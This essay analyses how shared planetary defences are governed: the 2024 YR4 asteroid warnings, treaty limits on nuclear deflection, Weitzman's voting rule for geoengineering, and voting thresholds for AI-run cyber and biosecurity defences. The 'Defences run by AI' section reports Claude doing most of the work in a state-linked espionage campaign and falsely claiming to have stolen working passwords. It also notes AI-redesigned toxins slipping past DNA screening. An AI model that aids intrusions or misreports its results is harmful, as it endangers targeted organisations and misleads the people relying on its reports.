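On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Three centres (one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency, and NEODyS) calculated the probability separately. *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) began preparing a notice once all three agreed that the probability had passed 1%. On 29 January 2025 the network reported a 1.3% chance to the United Nations, which passed the notice to all member states. This was the first such notice issued, according to *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

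Requiring three centres to agree is a 3-of-3 rule. Because the centres all worked from the same pool of telescope observations, their agreement was a good check on the calculations but did little to check the data.

It was less clear whether the trigger for planning missions had been met, because the threshold was 50 metres and estimates of the asteroid's size ran from 40 to 90. SMPAG met on 31 January anyway and concluded that it was too early to act. On 5 February, with the chance of impact at 1.6%, it decided it was premature to recommend particular missions. It planned to reconsider by early May, around when the asteroid would become too faint to see. IAWN's steering committee had meanwhile agreed to send further notices if the chance rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when observations ended (IAWN, 2025).

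The chance of impact peaked at 3.1% and then fell to about 1 in 26,000 by 23 February, according to IAWN's final notification (2025). This pattern is normal. The places where the asteroid might be on the day form a long strip, and Earth at first covers about 1% of it. New observations shorten the strip, so Earth covers a growing share for as long as it is still inside. Usually the strip then shrinks until Earth is outside it, and the chance drops almost to zero. A rising chance is therefore a poor reason to expect it to keep rising.

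So the thresholds set off a warning, meetings and extra observations, all cheap and easy to stop. Building a spacecraft remained a political decision, which governments were lucky never to have to make. *2024 YR4* (*2024 YR4*, 2026), a search for earlier images of the asteroid, points out that observers could not expect to see it again from the ground until 2028, too late to prepare a deflection mission. Had the chance of impact still been 3% in the spring of 2025, governments would have had to start work on a mission that would probably prove unnecessary, or risk waiting.

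Starting work could have been reasonable. DART cost about $325 million. At a 3% chance of impact, a similar mission certain to succeed would be worth its cost if an impact would cause more than about $11 billion in damage. The damage might be far lower if the asteroid hit the ocean and far higher if it hit a large city. No threshold required anyone to make this calculation or pay for a mission.

The asteroid also had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon until the James Webb Space Telescope observed it again in February 2026. NASA (2026) then ruled out a lunar impact and predicted that the asteroid would pass the Moon at about 21,200 km. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) gives a distance of 22,900 km and reports that the new orbit rules out a collision with Earth for the next hundred years. Also in February 2026, IAWN's steering committee decided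 that a possible impact on the Moon did not need a formal alert, though it might reconsider if people there were in danger (IAWN's *Summary*, 2026).

The episode was a good test of how quickly the network could issue and withdraw a warning. It doesn't show how SMPAG would handle a real threat, because agreeing to wait is easier for twenty agencies than deciding whose rocket to use.

### Who could order a nuclear deflection

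A nuclear explosion beside an asteroid vaporises part of its surface, and the escaping gas pushes it the other way. A NASA report for Congress in 2007 judged this 10 to 100 times more effective than the alternatives it studied. But three treaties stand in the way, according to an expert legal group that advised the agencies (SMPAG, 2021):

- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from stationing nuclear weapons in space. The experts found no exception for planetary defence.
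- The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits any nuclear explosion in space, whatever its purpose.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 forbids nuclear powers to hand over nuclear devices or control of them, which would prevent some kinds of joint mission.

The Security Council could override all three treaties by treating the asteroid as a threat to the peace, but any permanent member could veto that. The General Assembly could then recommend a mission, but this would not override the treaties. A state could also act alone and plead necessity. The plea would fail unless a nuclear device were the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril" and the mission did not seriously harm the essential interests of other states.

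The requirement that a danger be "imminent" suits asteroid deflection poorly, because deflection works best many years before impact. The International Court of Justice partly eased this problem in 1997, when it held that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain. But a 10% chance of impact is not certain, so a government might have to wait for better observations, and the asteroid would need a larger push by then.

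Byers and Boley describe a 2019 exercise in which participants had eight years to stop a fictional asteroid headed for Denver. They could not agree on sending a nuclear device, even as a backup, and instead sent six spacecraft to ram the asteroid, three of which reached it. The main body missed Earth, but a 60-metre fragment broke off and headed for New York, and there was no longer time to save the city. The organisers scripted what happened to the asteroid, so the exercise is weak evidence about the physics, but the disagreement is plausible. As of October 2025, SMPAG's own study of the nuclear option was still a compilation of existing literature.

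### States in the path of a partial deflection

A deflection that is too weak can also move the impact point to another country instead of making the asteroid miss Earth. Byers and Boley simulated pushes of different strengths on the fictional asteroid from the 2019 exercise, all 7.7 years before its impact date. By their formula, each millimetre per second of velocity change applied that early moves the asteroid's path by about 1,400 km. Spacecraft that ram an asteroid can usually push it much more easily in one direction than the other, so the countries newly put at risk may have no connection with those first threatened.

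If a spacecraft moved an asteroid and this caused damage on the ground, the launching state would probably have to pay. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state is liable for harm its space objects cause on the ground, even if it took every precaution. The spacecraft would have caused the harm only indirectly, but the legal experts thought this would ordinarily be enough. The state would also find it harder to plead necessity if the mission put another country in serious danger.

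Deflecting an asteroid can put another country at risk, which raises the question of whether that country should have a veto. Suppose an asteroid will certainly hit a city of one million in country A, and a deflection has a 10% chance of falling short and hitting a city of the same size in country B. The mission would reduce expected deaths from up to a million to 100,000, but B would have good reason to veto it because it would face a new risk. If B had no protection, though, the other states might choose a cheap deflection that moves the impact point across B's territory over a safer, more expensive one. A fair compromise would let B insist on spare spacecraft and compensation promised in advance, and vote on the direction of the deflection, but not stop the mission.

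### One state's hand on the thermostat

Solar geoengineering, another proposed defence, would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. An early programme is estimated to cost a few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities, with Application to Geoengineering*, calls this a free-driver problem, because cooling is so cheap that the state wanting the most can impose it on everybody. Cutting emissions has the opposite problem, since it is so expensive that each state is tempted to leave it to others.

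Weitzman proposes a vote. Let each degree of cooling beyond what a state wants cost it a, and let each degree it lacks cost it b. If a share s of the states want more cooling, a small increase gains them s × b and costs the rest (1 − s) × a. The increase is worthwhile when the gain is greater, or

s > a/(a + b).

The threshold is one half if too much cooling is as bad as too little, and two thirds if it is twice as bad. Under these assumptions, a vote with this threshold produces the same cooling that a planner minimising everybody's total loss would choose.

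Suppose the five owners want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 degrees of cooling, and too much costs 2 per degree while too little costs 1:

| Degrees of cooling | Owners who want more | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 9.0 |

A two-thirds vote requires four of the five owners. Four want more than zero cooling, but only three want more than 0.2, so cooling stops at 0.2, where the total loss is lowest. If the owner who wants the most cooling acted alone, the total loss would be three times as large as with no cooling. Owners also have no reason to lie, because at each step they only have to say whether they want more.

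This threshold resembles the one for bombing a suspected weapons plant, but the owners disagree about different things. Owners deciding whether to bomb the plant want the same result and disagree about the evidence, while owners deciding on a climate intervention may agree on all the evidence and still want different temperatures.

The model treats all states as equally sensitive. If 0.2 degrees of cooling disrupted the monsoon in one country and slightly improved summers in four others, the four would outvote it. Weighting votes by the harm each state expects would help, but it would give states a reason to exaggerate that harm. Cooling also changes rainfall, and its effects depend on where the particles go, so states might agree on a temperature and still disagree about the programme.

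The greatest weakness of Weitzman's rule is enforcement. The state that most needs restraining is by assumption able to act alone, and the rule gives it no new reason to obey. In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo and colleagues (2020) tested the free-driver problem with paid volunteers and found that groups did cool too much. When players could also cancel one another's cooling, many spent money on opposing efforts and the losses were heavy. Volunteers playing for small sums are only a rough guide to how governments would behave.

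If states suddenly ended a large programme, the warming it had offset would return quickly, because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two. Under Weitzman's rule, just over a third of the states can lower the cooling when too much cooling is twice as bad as too little. The owners should also limit how fast the cooling can fall.

### Defences run by AI

Some attacks move too fast for a committee to decide how to respond. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. At its peak, Claude sent several requests a second, while Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and closing the accounts. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting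 that it had stolen passwords that did not work. A defensive AI that made similar mistakes would raise false alarms.

AI systems can already do some of the work of cyber defence. In the 2025 final of a competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, they found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them without human help. The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, provides for a network of national and cross-border centres that will use AI to detect attacks and share warnings.

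Many companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, which is a first defence against engineered pathogens. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins, and screening software often missed the new versions. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

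Detecting an attack and refusing a suspicious order are fairly uncontroversial. States would find it much harder to agree on a shared system that could strike back, for example by wiping the computers an attack came from. Attackers often work through hijacked machines, so the system might wipe a hospital's records. Like a partial asteroid deflection, this would protect one country by harming another that had done nothing.

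### A rule for each function

A shared defence does at least three jobs, and the costs of error differ so much between them that a single voting rule would suit only one:

| Function | Who can start it | If the owners do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and warning | any one owner or detector that meets a published test | the warning stands, along with the evidence and any objections |
| Reversible blocking | an automatic trigger | the block ends after 24 hours unless 3 of 5 renew it, and after 30 days unless 4 of 5 do |
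| Destructive action | 4 of 5 owners, or all five if a mistake could start a war | no action |

No owner should be able to veto a warning, because a needless warning does little harm, while suppressing a real one may do a great deal. The main protection against false warnings is open data. Astronomers in any country could check the orbit of 2024 YR4, and an owner that kept raising false alarms about cyberattacks would soon lose credibility if it had to publish the evidence.

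Blocking, such as cutting off a server or holding a DNA order for a day, needs to be automatic because minutes can matter. This is acceptable because owners can undo a block. The expiry date makes the owners review each case, and the higher voting threshold after a month prevents a bare majority from turning a precaution into an embargo. Each owner should remain free to protect its own network for as long as it likes.

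Destructive action can't be undone, so it should require human approval, and from more people than a reversible action would. As with the suspected weapons plant, at least one party voting yes should have its own source of evidence.

Asteroid missions fit this scheme with one change. Building a spacecraft is reversible, since governments can cancel it, so it could start automatically. A sensible trigger would be a chance of impact still above 1% when the asteroid fades from view, the case in which IAWN planned to send another notice about 2024 YR4. Requiring four of five votes to deflect the asteroid is too strict once an impact on a city is certain, because doing nothing is the worst choice. A simple majority should be enough to ram the asteroid, provided the protections for countries in its new path apply. Using a nuclear device should still need four of five because of the danger that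 Sagan and Ostro described. Geoengineering should be treated as destructive action, even though it starts gently, because the owners could not safely end a large programme suddenly.

### A false alarm, a hostile bloc and a fast attack

Suppose the five owners' detector receives 1,000 false reports of attacks in a year and classifies 10% of them as real, triggering 100 needless blocks. If the owners judge independently of the detector and of one another, with the error rates used earlier, they renew only about one of these blocks after the first day. If they voted on destructive action in all 100 cases, they would wrongly approve it about once in 22 years under a four-of-five rule and about once in 1,000 years under a unanimity rule. One error in 22 years might be tolerable if the action is wiping a server, but not if it is bombing a nuclear power.

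The blocks do limited harm only if owners can undo them. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. Whoever runs a shared defence should therefore test each new kind of block on a few machines first and rehearse removing it.

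A hostile bloc of three could keep a block on a rival for a month, but would need a fourth vote to extend it or to take destructive action. If the bloc presented a false report, at least one of the other two owners would believe it 19% of the time, which is uncomfortably high. Under a unanimity rule both would have to believe it, which would happen 1% of the time. This is another reason to require unanimity when the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A bloc of two helping the attacker could veto destructive action and let a shared block lapse after a month, but it could not suppress the warning or stop the other three from protecting themselves.

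Only the automatic block can stop an attack that is faster than any vote. The detector catches 80% of real attacks, so one in five gets through at first. Some attacks might also be stoppable only by destroying something within minutes, and this scheme would not stop those. Even so, an automatic strike would be worse unless wrongful strikes did little harm compared with missed attacks, because false reports alone would have set off the detector 100 times in the year. The owners would do better to spend money on backups, spare equipment and vaccines, which reduce the harm from attacks that get through and need no emergency vote.
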